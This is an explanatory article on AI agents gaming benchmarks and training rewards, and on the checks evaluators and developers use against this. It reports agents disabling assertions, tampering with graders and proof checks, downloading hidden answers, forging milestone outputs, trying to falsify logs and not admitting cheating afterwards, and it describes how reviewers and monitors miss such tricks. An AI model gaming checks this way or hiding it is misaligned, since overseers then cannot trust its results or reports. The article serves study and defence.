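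Rejecting the cheat offered limited protection. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Cheating also carried over to new tasks. When given a new task and an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. An evaluator who lets agents share their work should therefore both reject a detected cheat and remove it from the record.

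### Repairing graders and closing shortcuts

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a coding agent could repair the ten benchmarks after BenchJack's attacks. The first repairs stopped nearly all of the original attacks. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks, it found new exploits, and only four repairs reduced the share of tasks it could game by more than half. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified remained highly vulnerable.

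The failed repairs all left the tests running in an environment that the agent controlled, so blocking one file or command still left the agent many other ways to interfere. Designers have to separate the tests from the agent's environment, for example by running the grader on a clean system that receives only the agent's finished work.

Four benchmarks responded well to three rounds of attack and repair: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of their tasks that BenchJack could game fell from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. These figures are encouraging, but the researchers chose these four because their designs had already proved sounder. Zero also means only that BenchJack found no further attack, and an attacker that works differently might still find one.

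Thaman obtained a similar improvement by closing shortcuts in the agent's environment. Simple changes, such as removing access to the grader's files, reduced the average rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The changes did not reduce success at the tasks. Once o3 could no longer reach the answer file, it solved the log task honestly, so the shortcut had hidden its ability to do the task.

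For some tasks, evaluators cannot close every shortcut. Tasks like SUPER's need internet access to download packages. Allowing only package downloads is safer, though the agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated through a system meant to allow only that. Evaluators can also write new tasks whose solutions nobody has published, but they have to write more as those tasks become known.

Evaluators can also keep some tests hidden, so that an agent cannot tailor its program to them. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) created programming tasks in which agents could easily cheat, and compared ways of detecting the cheating. Hidden tests caught very little that an LLM judge had not already found. They can still catch a program that relies on memorised answers, but they don't help if the agent finds the real solution online.

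### Telling agents not to cheat

Instructions take almost no effort to add, and Dreadnode's results suggest they work well. The severe instruction cut the share of runs with a cheating attempt from 33.0% to 8.5%, and clean passes increased. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, where stricter instructions reduced cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%.

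Models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.8 went from attempting to cheat on 65.2% of tasks to none under the severe instruction, while Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17.4% throughout. A shorter online version of the study (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the instructions increased cheating in four models, but the full paper attributes these increases to chance. Each model attempted each task only once per instruction, and the researchers estimate that the number of tasks a model passes could vary by about four between identical tests.

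The severe instruction also changed how agents cheated. Runs in which the agent searched the web for the solution fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which it searched its own environment for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched their environment who had not done so before. The instruction lists several places where an answer might be, which may have given some of these models the idea. In seven runs, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

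Eight models still produced at least one gamed pass under the severe instruction. The true number may be higher, because the instruction listed mostly the same actions that the auditors were looking for, and an agent that used a different shortcut could have gone undetected. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this problem by planting detectable shortcuts in terminal tasks and testing whether instructions also deter agents from using shortcuts that the instructions do not mention.

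## Which gamed passes process checks catch and which they miss

A gamed pass may lack a landmark or contain a forbidden event, or a reviewer may notice the cheating in the trajectory. Which of these happens depends on how the agent cheated.

| How the agent cheated | Is a landmark missing? | Does a forbidden-event check catch it? | Does a review catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the final answer | Yes, unless the agent forged it | If a rule covers the source | Usually |
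| Copied a whole solution and ran it | No | If a rule covers the source | Usually |
| Invented a result | Yes, unless the agent forged it | Rarely | Usually |
| Tailored its code to the visible tests | Usually not | Rarely | If the reviewer knows what a real solution looks like |
| Tampered with the grader | Often not | If a rule covers the files or settings | If the record is complete |
| Gave instructions to an LLM judge | Only if the agent also skipped work | If a program scans for such text | Less reliably, because an LLM reviewer may follow them too |

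Landmarks work best against an agent that skips the work. In the running task, an agent that copies the published score never trains a model, so its output contains no message that training has finished. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent had to work out which of a telecom company's records belonged to the same customer. The agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers, converted them to the required format and passed all ten tests. Another run earned the same reward with a matching program built from the visible records. A landmark based on that program's output would have distinguished the two runs.

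A very short successful run is a similar clue. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, suggest looking more closely at such runs.

Landmark checks don't catch an agent that copies a whole solution and runs it. In SUPER, an agent that finds and runs the published expert notebook will print every landmark.

Process checks also fail when the agent does most of the work and cheats at one point. Zheng and colleagues found that agents typically start to cheat partway through a run, after legitimate work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that triggered an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is not met. The bug report suggested removing duplicate entries from the data, but o4-mini disabled the assertion and passed. It would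 also have met landmarks for editing the program and passing the tests.

Tampering with the grader can also leave the landmarks intact. In another of Zheng and colleagues' cases, an agent asked to prove a theorem in Lean switched on a setting that skips Lean's final check, then submitted an invalid proof. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch in a separate environment, but the setting was part of the submitted code, so the rebuild kept it. A landmark such as "the project builds without errors" would still have been met.

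A forbidden-event check could have caught either agent if the designer had thought of the trick in advance. A rule against editing the test files would not have stopped o4-mini, because the assertion was in the program itself.

### Forged landmarks

An agent can also produce a landmark without doing the work behind it. This is easiest when the check only tests whether a file exists. In early prototypes of *CUA-Gym* (2026), a system for generating training tasks for computer-use agents, one check awarded points if a spreadsheet existed in the right folder, so an empty file was enough. The system now rejects such checks automatically.

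In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents setting up a repository replaced missing packages with stand-ins they had written themselves, and the tests passed. In the running task, an agent that did this would reach the landmark for a working installation without the real package. Telling agents not to replace packages made this less common but did not prevent it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The samples were small.

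In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) look for forgery by tracing each value in an agent's answer to its source. A program checks whether the value appears in the output of a command, in the files and instructions the agent received, or in text the agent typed by hand. A correct number that the agent typed by hand is suspicious. Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent invents a value and has its own script write it, the value looks computed. A command that prints "training completed" gets past a landmark check in the same way.

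The researchers tested five agents on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Every agent had some passes with no traceable computation, and the highest rate of such passes was ten times the lowest. Only 19 of 84 passes cleared all four checks. Besides traceable computation, the checks test whether regrading gives the same result, whether the agent reported its result truthfully and whether repeated runs agree, so the 65 rejected passes were not all gamed.

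More reliable evidence has to come from somewhere the agent cannot write to. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, looked for ways to falsify the logs. Zheng and colleagues' system, BenchShield, collects evidence from the software that hosts the run. It records what the agent did to protected files, which files reached the grader and where the score came from. With this evidence, it identified reward hacking with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a detector that read only the transcript.

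That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the detector did worse than random guessing and so represents transcript review poorly. Zheng and colleagues paired cheating runs with honest runs of the same tasks, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

A simple way to improve landmark checks is to test what a step produced instead of a message about it. In the running task, the grader could load the saved model in a clean environment and measure its score on the user's data. An empty file would fail, and a printed message would make no difference. An agent could still submit a downloaded model, and the grader could detect this only from a record of the agent's network use.

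Even a complete record may not show whether an action was cheating. In the telecom case, the submitted file had the right name and format and reached the grader in the permitted way. Someone still had to recognise that the downloaded files contained the answers. Zheng and colleagues analysed six standard ways of isolating agents and graders, and none solved this problem.

### Broken rules and false statements

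The largest percentages in this field come from compliance checks. Cao and colleagues' method, called Procedure-Aware Evaluation, uses a gate with six conditions:

gated success = task success × followed the policy × stated the policy correctly × reported its actions truthfully × reported data accurately × respected the user's wishes × answered the user's questions

Each factor is 1 or 0. If an agent changes a booking correctly but tells the customer the wrong price, its gated success is zero.

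Cao and colleagues applied the gate to runs by three models on τ-bench's online shop and airline tasks:

| Model | Shop, original | Shop, gated | Airline, original | Airline, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

The gate disqualified between 27% and 78% of successes and reversed a ranking. On the shop tasks, Mistral Large 3 led Kimi K2 Thinking 68% to 61% before gating but trailed 16% to 27% after it.

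The researchers then read all 131 airline runs that the gate had disqualified. They agreed with the LLM judge on 94% to 95% of these runs, depending on the model. The judge's mistakes included treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as a contradiction. This is good evidence that most flags were right, but because the researchers read only flagged runs, it does not show how many violations the judge missed.

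Very few of the violations look like reward hacking. False statements about the policy, the data or the agent's own actions made up 54% of GPT-5's errors, 67% of Kimi's and 69% of Mistral's. Broken policy rules were another 35%, 30% and 24%. Mistral, for example, invented flight details and miscalculated refunds. An agent gains nothing in τ-bench by misinforming a customer, because the score depends mainly on the final state of the database. The study shows that correct outcomes can hide bad service, but it is weak evidence that process checks catch gaming.

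Some rule violations may also be the benchmark's fault. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. In nine of them, the expected actions conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. An agent might have to break the policy to pass such a task, and the gate would then reject that pass.

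### Reviewing the whole trajectory

A reviewer can notice cheating that no landmark or rule covers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a review system it built because it had too many transcripts to read by hand. Three language models each receive the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what does and does not count. The list includes an "other" category for new kinds. Each model rates the likelihood of cheating from 1 to 10 and points to the relevant messages. The system reports a case if the average rating is at least 5.

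People then checked every reported case of successful cheating. Hamin and Edelman give these lower bounds:

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched online for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for particular tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed a server without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

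These percentages are of all runs, including failed ones, so the share of passes that were gamed is higher. They come from models released up to 2025. Attempts at gaming were much more common than successes. For example, every model guessed at a flag in at least one Cybench task, and no guess was right.

The CVE-Bench figure shows why a check needs to cover how the agent produced an effect. In one task, GPT-4o had to exploit a specific software flaw to make a server stop responding. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grader recorded a success because it tested only whether the server responded. A landmark based on the server's state would also have counted this as a success.

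The reviewing models at first misclassified many honest Cybench solutions as cheating because the tasks hide flags in so many different ways. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the models' reliability "improved significantly" when they received the intended solution, though CAISI gives no figure. Clearer rules in the agents' instructions also reduced false alarms, presumably because they gave the reviewers a firmer standard to apply.

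CAISI found it useful to start with overzealous reviewers. They might flag every internet search, or every success that differed from the intended solution. People can discard the false alarms and refine the criteria, but they cannot correct a case that no reviewer flagged. A simple keyword search is a poor substitute because it can miss unexpected wording, as Dubois and colleagues found when they used one to look for runs in which a model had refused to do the task.

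Cheating is harder to find in long runs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, a collection of 169 research runs that contain reward hacking. The median run is over a million characters long and has 264 commands, only one of which is a hack, so a reviewer may have little evidence to work with. The researchers inserted the hacks in 128 of the runs, so the collection may not show how often agents cheat only once.

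Kirgis and colleagues nevertheless argue that evaluators should analyse trajectories as a normal part of testing. They say that building better benchmarks would not be enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut in a long task. They also dispute that an agent succeeds when it finds a shortcut, since a benchmark should predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, where the shortcut may not exist.

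The third objection is that LLM reviewers are expensive and unreliable, so they bring back the problems they are meant to solve. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. That is convincing for known kinds of cheating, such as searching for a published flag, but less so for a new trick hidden in one command out of hundreds.

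Reviews can also raise a score. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty airline tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that agents consistently passed only about 2% of the faulty tasks. An evaluator who reads only the passes would miss such errors.

### What the agent says about its own cheating

In July 2026, AISI reported that models in its cybersecurity tests often did not mention their cheating in their chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out as they work. A reviewer looking there for an admission might therefore not find one. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating, because it varies how much it writes before each action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

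Asking the agent afterwards did not work well either. Models did not reliably admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

AISI's own monitor is a language model that reads the agent's actions as well as its reasoning. AISI tested it on cheating that people had already found, but it may miss other cases, so AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. An admission is still useful evidence of cheating, but its absence is only weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat.

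### Traps that record cheating automatically

Evaluators can avoid some of these difficulties by planting a shortcut and recording whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in text-based games such as Wordle. The researchers gave agents a simulated file system with one file containing the solution, and a program flagged any agent that read it. Some games also had a planted bug that the agent could exploit, and in two-player games a file revealed the opponent's instructions.

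Across the 12 models compared, the share of runs in which a model read the hidden solution ranged from 0% to 56.3%. A model's result on one trap poorly predicted its result on another. For example, GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of runs.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 command-line tasks. Each task contains a folder with the reference solution and the tests, and a program records any access to these files. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni report these rates for three of the five models:

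| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any unintended way of solving the task | 15.9% | 25.0% | 59.8% |

The first two models cheated less when the instruction included a general warning, but Gemini did not. Gemini still read the folder in 16.3% of its runs when the instruction named it as off-limits.

This kind of trap gives almost no false alarms about access, because the program records it directly. However, it misses every other exploit, so an agent that leaves the folder alone but tampers with the grader gets a clean record. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni describe the method as "sound but not complete" and the rates as lower bounds.

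The choice of trap can also change which model looks worst. Among four models tested on several benchmarks, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. On EvilGenie, none of the four cheated in more than 2% of runs. A low rate on one set of traps is therefore weak evidence that an agent won't cheat in other ways.

An agent that accesses the files is not necessarily cheating deliberately. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not tell agents to leave them alone. In one run without an instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. In the study of text-based games, Roth and colleagues point out that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. The score is unreliable whether or not the agent meant to cheat, but only some of these runs show an agent trying to deceive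 anyone.

### How often a flag is right

Landmarks don't have this precision, because honest agents sometimes miss them. Suppose that 90% of gamed passes miss a landmark, and so do 10% of honest passes, because some agents use a different valid method. These rates are assumptions for illustration. If g is the share of passes that are gamed, then:

share of flags that are right = 0.9g ÷ (0.9g + 0.1(1 − g))

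The same check gives very different results when cheating is rare and when it is common:

| Out of 1,000 passes | 5% gamed | 37% gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed passes | 50 | 370 |
| Gamed passes flagged | 45 | 333 |
| Honest passes | 950 | 630 |
| Honest passes flagged | 95 | 63 |
| Flags that are right | 45 of 140 (32%) | 333 of 396 (84%) |

When 5% of passes are gamed, about two out of three flags fall on honest runs. Both assumed rates are realistic, since Dreadnode found rates of 5.9% on Cybench with its severe instruction against cheating and 37.1% with no such instruction.

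Cheating rates vary even more widely in other audits. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs at Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, they confirmed cheating in at least one passing attempt on 73% of the tasks they compared for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench, they report rates of 1% to 5% for several Claude models.

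*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited runs from 15 benchmarks and found problems that affected the score in 0% to 67% of runs, depending on the benchmark, though some samples consisted of runs that already looked suspicious. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, confirmed only four cases in 4,352 runs. If one pass in 1,000 were gamed, fewer than one in 100 flagged passes would actually be gamed.

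An evaluator therefore needs to know roughly what share of passes are gamed before deciding how to interpret a flag, and can estimate this by reading a random sample of passes. A rate taken from another model or benchmark, or from the same benchmark with different instructions, may be badly misleading.

Cancelling every flagged pass could make a score less accurate. In the 5% case, 950 of the 1,000 recorded passes are honest, so the total is 50 too high. Cancellation leaves 860 passes, which is 90 too low. In the 37% case, cancellation changes the total from 370 too high to 26 too low. With these error rates, cancellation brings the total closer to the truth only if more than about 8% of passes are gamed.

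The total can also hide unfairness between agents. In the 37% case, 63 honest passes would still lose credit. An agent that often uses unusual methods would lose credit for more of its honest passes than one that works like the expert who wrote the reference solution.

Adding a second check can make flags much more reliable if the two checks make mistakes for different reasons. Suppose a landmark check and a reviewer each flag 90% of gamed passes and 10% of honest ones, independently of each other. If 5% of passes are gamed, 32% of the passes flagged by the landmark check are gamed, compared with 81% of those flagged by both. However, requiring both flags catches only 81% of gamed passes, down from 90%. Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent, since an unusual but honest method could both skip a landmark and look suspicious to a reviewer.

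### When a flag can cancel a score

A missing landmark should start a review, but to cancel a score, an evaluator needs evidence that a specific action affected the result, preferably from a record the agent could not change. One example is a network log showing that the agent downloaded the answers, together with a submission that matches them.

The link between an agent's action and the result matters because agents also try things that have no effect. The agent that submitted the invalid Lean proof had earlier tried to edit stored build files, but the edit never reached the grader. When an agent searches a repository's history, Luo and colleagues check for this link with a program that compares what the agent found with what it submitted.

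Several teams make it hard to classify a run as gamed. Luo and colleagues treat a pass as legitimate unless a judge finds evidence against it. A second judge then tries to overturn the first verdict, and another model settles any disagreement. This step changed 7.9% of the verdicts. Sediqin and colleagues require a majority of three votes before they call an unclear case gamed, and they report their findings beside the original score without changing it. *Occamy-1.0* confirms a case of gaming only if a specific action caused the manipulation, and leaves cases with missing evidence for people to review.

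People also find it difficult to tell whether a pass is legitimate, undeserved or deliberately gamed. Two members of Luo and colleagues' team separately sorted 39 passes into these categories. They agreed on 31, and one of them was consistently stricter. The automated judges matched them on all 31, but those were probably the easier cases.

CAISI recommends that evaluators find and discard the affected runs by hand when violations are rare. If violations are common, an LLM judge can become part of the scoring system and automatically fail any run that breaks the rules. As the calculation above shows, a flag is more likely to be right when cheating is common, but the judge still needs a low false-alarm rate.

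Agents also need to know the rules if breaking them will count as failure. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench did not say that agents had to use the specified flaw. The new instructions do, and they also state that crashing the server another way counts as a failed attempt.

If an agent finds the answer by accident or breaks an unstated rule, the evaluator can discard the run without recording a failure. The agent may well be able to do the task honestly, so the fairest response is to remove the shortcut and run the task again. Luo and colleagues recommend auditing the new run too, because an agent may reach the same answer by another path.

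## What happens when process checks become training rewards

Developers can train an agent with the same checks that evaluators use to measure what it does. In reinforcement learning, actions that earned a high reward become more likely. A weak agent may almost never earn a reward that comes only at the end of a long task, so developers add rewards for reaching landmarks along the way.

A landmark works as a measure of progress because agents normally reach it only by making progress. Once agents are rewarded for reaching it, training favours the easiest way to get there. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added reward is one more thing for the agent to exploit.

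Suppose an agent has to load a dataset, train a model and print the model's score. A developer gives the agent 5 points for printing the correct score and 1 point each time one of three milestone messages appears. The task takes 10 actions, and a run can last up to 30.

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does the task and stops | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Reloads the data 20 times, then does the task | 20 + 8 = 28 |
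| Reloads the data 30 times | 30 |

The agent gets the most reward by never training a model. An evaluator who counted each landmark once would score that run at only 33%, so the same three messages can work well as a measurement but badly as a reward.

Rewarding each milestone only once prevents this trick. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that one-time bonuses can still change which runs an agent prefers. Suppose the repository's own script prints all three messages but gives the correct score only half the time, while code written by the agent prints none of them and is always correct. The agent would earn an average of 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 points by using the script and 5 by writing its own code, so training would favour the less reliable method.

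### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add bonuses without changing which behaviour is best. In their method, potential-based reward shaping, the developer gives every state of the environment a number called its potential, Φ, which should be higher the closer the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus:

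F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, all rewards count equally.

Klassen's (2016) lecture on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. The bicycle can then go forward and back for ever, gaining a point each time. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. Their simulated cyclist rode in circles around the starting point because they rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away.

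With potentials, a move back costs as much as the move forward earned. If γ is 1, the bonuses around a loop through states A, B and C add up to zero:

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

In the dataset example, the potential could be the number of different milestones reached so far. Loading the data for the first time raises the potential from 0 to 1 and earns a point, but loading it again leaves the potential at 1 and earns nothing.

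The same cancellation happens over a whole run. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that for a run of N steps from state s₀ to state s_N:

total with bonuses = original total + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can influence where a run ends, but not the potential of the starting state. Grześ gives an example with two endings. One is worth 0 points and has a potential of 1,000, while the other is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10. If γ is 1 and the starting potential is 0, the agent gets 1,000 points for the worse ending and 110 for the better one. To prevent the potential from favouring the worse ending like this, the designer must set it to zero wherever a run stops.

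Under this rule, a failed run earns no partial credit overall. An agent that loads the data, trains the model and then runs out of time earns 2 points in bonuses but loses both at the end. The bonuses can still help because they arrive right after the actions that earned them, but they would not help a training method that compares only the total rewards of whole runs.

To see why the best behaviour stays the same, let Q*(s, a) be the highest total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Adding the bonuses changes this value to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in state s, the actions keep their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that bonuses of any other form can change the best behaviour in some environments.

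### Why a learned judge may not qualify

The theorem assumes that the potential depends only on the state, so the state has to include everything that affects the potential. Ng and colleagues tested their method on a grid where an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and they included the list of collected flags in the state. With a milestone reward, the state likewise has to record which milestones the agent has reached.

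The theorem also takes the original reward as given, so if the final grader accepts a forged result, forging may be the best behaviour with or without the bonuses. The guarantee applies only to the best possible behaviour, not to what an agent has learned when training stops.

Many developers add the step scores of a process reward model directly to the reward. Because the scores for approved steps add up instead of cancelling out, a long series of plausible steps can earn more than a short correct solution.

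Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, looked for reward hacking in about 84,000 recorded solutions to 5,750 questions. Each line of a solution had a score of 1 or −1, and the researchers added these scores to the reward for the final answer. About 30% of the solutions with the highest total for their question had a wrong answer.

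One of their corrections subtracts a solution's average line score from every line. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and −1 become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, which add up to zero. With this correction, no wrong solution ranked first. The comparison used existing solutions, so it shows that the correction removed the incentive to produce long wrong answers, but it doesn't show how well a model would learn with it.

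A judge can also supply the potential. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a language model scores how close a state is to the current subgoal, and the agent receives the difference between successive scores as a reward. An inaccurate judge might then slow learning without changing the best behaviour, provided it always gives the same state the same score.

According to *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), exact shaping is rarely practical in complex environments because nobody knows the true potentials, so many methods accept weaker guarantees to make learning easier. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the theorem for runs of limited length, but its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the final result.

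### Milestone rewards for phone agents

Milestone rewards can help agents learn even without the guarantee. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, trained agents that operate an Android phone by looking at the screen and tapping. Their method, ADMIRE, takes its milestones from the agent's own successes:

1. A language model reads a successful run and lists its key steps, such as "Search button clicked".
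2. When the agent finds a better route, the language model updates the list.
3. In later runs, a program compares a description of each action with the next milestone on the list. If the two are similar enough in meaning, the agent gets a reward and the program moves on to the following milestone.

The agent must reach the milestones in order and gets credit for each one only once per run. In a successful run, only the steps that reach a milestone earn the extra reward. In a failed run, every step earns a reward equal to the share of milestones the agent reached, and steps that reach a milestone earn a further bonus. Finishing the task still earns its own reward, and the weight of the milestone rewards shrinks as training goes on.

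The researchers used two sizes of the Qwen2.5-VL model to compare ADMIRE with training on final results alone and with a conventional process reward. The table gives success rates on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks.

| Training reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| Final result only | 26.7% | 39.7% |
| Process reward | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 44.0% |

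ADMIRE's headline gain of more than 10 percentage points is over models with no further training. Compared with training on final results alone, its milestones added 4.3 points for both models, or five of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. On the hardest tasks, the 7B model's success rate was 9.5% with final results alone and 19.0% with ADMIRE. These percentages are consistent with a group of 21 tasks, in which case the difference would be two tasks.

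The benefit is more likely to be real because ADMIRE also led to higher success rates than either alternative in a simulated web shop and a text-based household game, with three different training algorithms. Its advantage over rewarding final results alone ranged from about 2 to 9 points.

Updating the milestones seems to matter less than having them. With fixed milestones written by people, the 7B model averaged 52.2% over two phone benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for ADMIRE. Removing the basic reward for progress in failed runs hurt performance most. That reward breaks the rule that bonuses must be subtracted at the end of a run, so the theorem does not cover the part of ADMIRE that helped most.

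These success rates show that the agents learned more, but they don't measure how often an agent gamed a milestone. ADMIRE matches a description of the action and does not check the phone's state. An agent that could influence the description might therefore forge a milestone, as agents can forge landmarks in a text log.

### Paying for good steps only when the result is right

Another safeguard is to put a gate on the process reward. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used one to train a judge that compares two long answers and can first search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature for evidence. The reward is:

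R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) × λ × R_tool

R_EM is 1 if the judge chooses the better answer and 0 otherwise. R_tool rewards choosing a suitable search tool, and λ is its weight, normally 0.5. The sign term is 1 after a correct judgment and 0 after a wrong one, so a wrong judgment gets no reward, whichever search tool the judge chose.

When Hu and colleagues removed the gate, the judge searched far too much, both in training and afterwards. They think this happened because good searches earned a reward even when the judgment was wrong. When they removed the tool reward, the judge mostly stopped searching and made worse judgments. Doubling the weight of the tool reward while keeping the gate made no significant difference. The evidence comes from one type of task and small models, but it fits the reloading example, where the agent could also collect rewards without finishing.

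The gate does not remove every bad incentive. Suppose one method judges correctly 90% of the time without searching, and another judges correctly 70% of the time with a suitable search. The first gets an average reward of 0.9 and the second gets 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, so training would favour the less accurate method. A small λ reduces this risk. With λ at 0.2, the second method would get 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84.

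A gate also withholds feedback from failed runs, and that feedback was the most useful part of ADMIRE. The loss was tolerable for Hu and colleagues because their judge chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing. A phone agent that succeeds in 18% of its runs would get no process reward in the other 82%. Gating therefore suits tasks at which the agent already succeeds fairly often. It also depends on the final check, since an agent that games that check also gets the process reward.

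### A process score that rises while success falls

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a small Llama model to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. For each action in each situation, a program averaged the final results of all the agent's games in which it had taken that action in that situation. A process reward model learned to predict these averages. The agent then learned to choose actions that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

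Choudhury repeated this cycle three times, training a new reward model on the improved agent's games each time. Success on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. GPT-4o scored 65.7% with the same instructions.

Training for too long against one reward model lowered the agent's success rate. In a test with a reward model based on 10,000 games, the rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while the process score kept rising. A developer who watched only the process score would have thought the agent was still improving.

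The reward model had learned from games played by an earlier version of the agent. As the agent changed, it could reach situations that were rare in those games, where the reward model's predictions were less reliable. Training would then reinforce any action that the reward model overrated. Choudhury tried to detect the problem by training several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would begin to disagree, but all their scores kept rising and the agent's decline was visible only in its success rate.

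Choudhury also tried adding guidance from a reference agent that succeeded in 65% of games. Without this guidance, success during one training run dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. When the guidance made up half of the training target, success rose steadily to 82%. The guidance measured how much each action raised the reference agent's expected success, so it had nearly the same form as Ng and colleagues' bonus, with that expected success as the potential.

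Other results are also mixed. In *AgentPRM* (2025), a reward model that accounts for progress between steps gave steadier training and better results than other reward models on two sets of agent tasks. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), which concerns written reasoning, models trained on process scores alone reached nearly perfect scores, but their accuracy hardly changed. Changes in style accounted for 43% of the gain in reward.

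### Penalising hacking during training

Developers can also use a process check as a penalty. In December 2025, researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let the model's code overwrite the function that ran the tests. Qwen almost never exploited the loophole before training, but after training without any safeguard, it did so on 79% of problems.

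A penalty based on a perfect detector reduced the rate of hacking to about zero, and the model learned to program at least as well as one trained without the loophole. But a developer with a perfect detector could use it to repair the grader, so the researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The probe was right only about 80% of the time during training, but a penalty based on it prevented hacking in all three training runs.

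In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated the test with ten training runs per method and trained for longer. This time, most runs with simple penalties based on a probe or an LLM judge still learned to exploit the loophole, and the models ended up worse at programming than those trained without the loophole.

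The probes' training data probably explains much of the difference. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of this exact hack, while the simple probe in the later study was trained on other material. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of the hack, it suppressed the behaviour again. Developers can collect such examples only for a hack they already know about.

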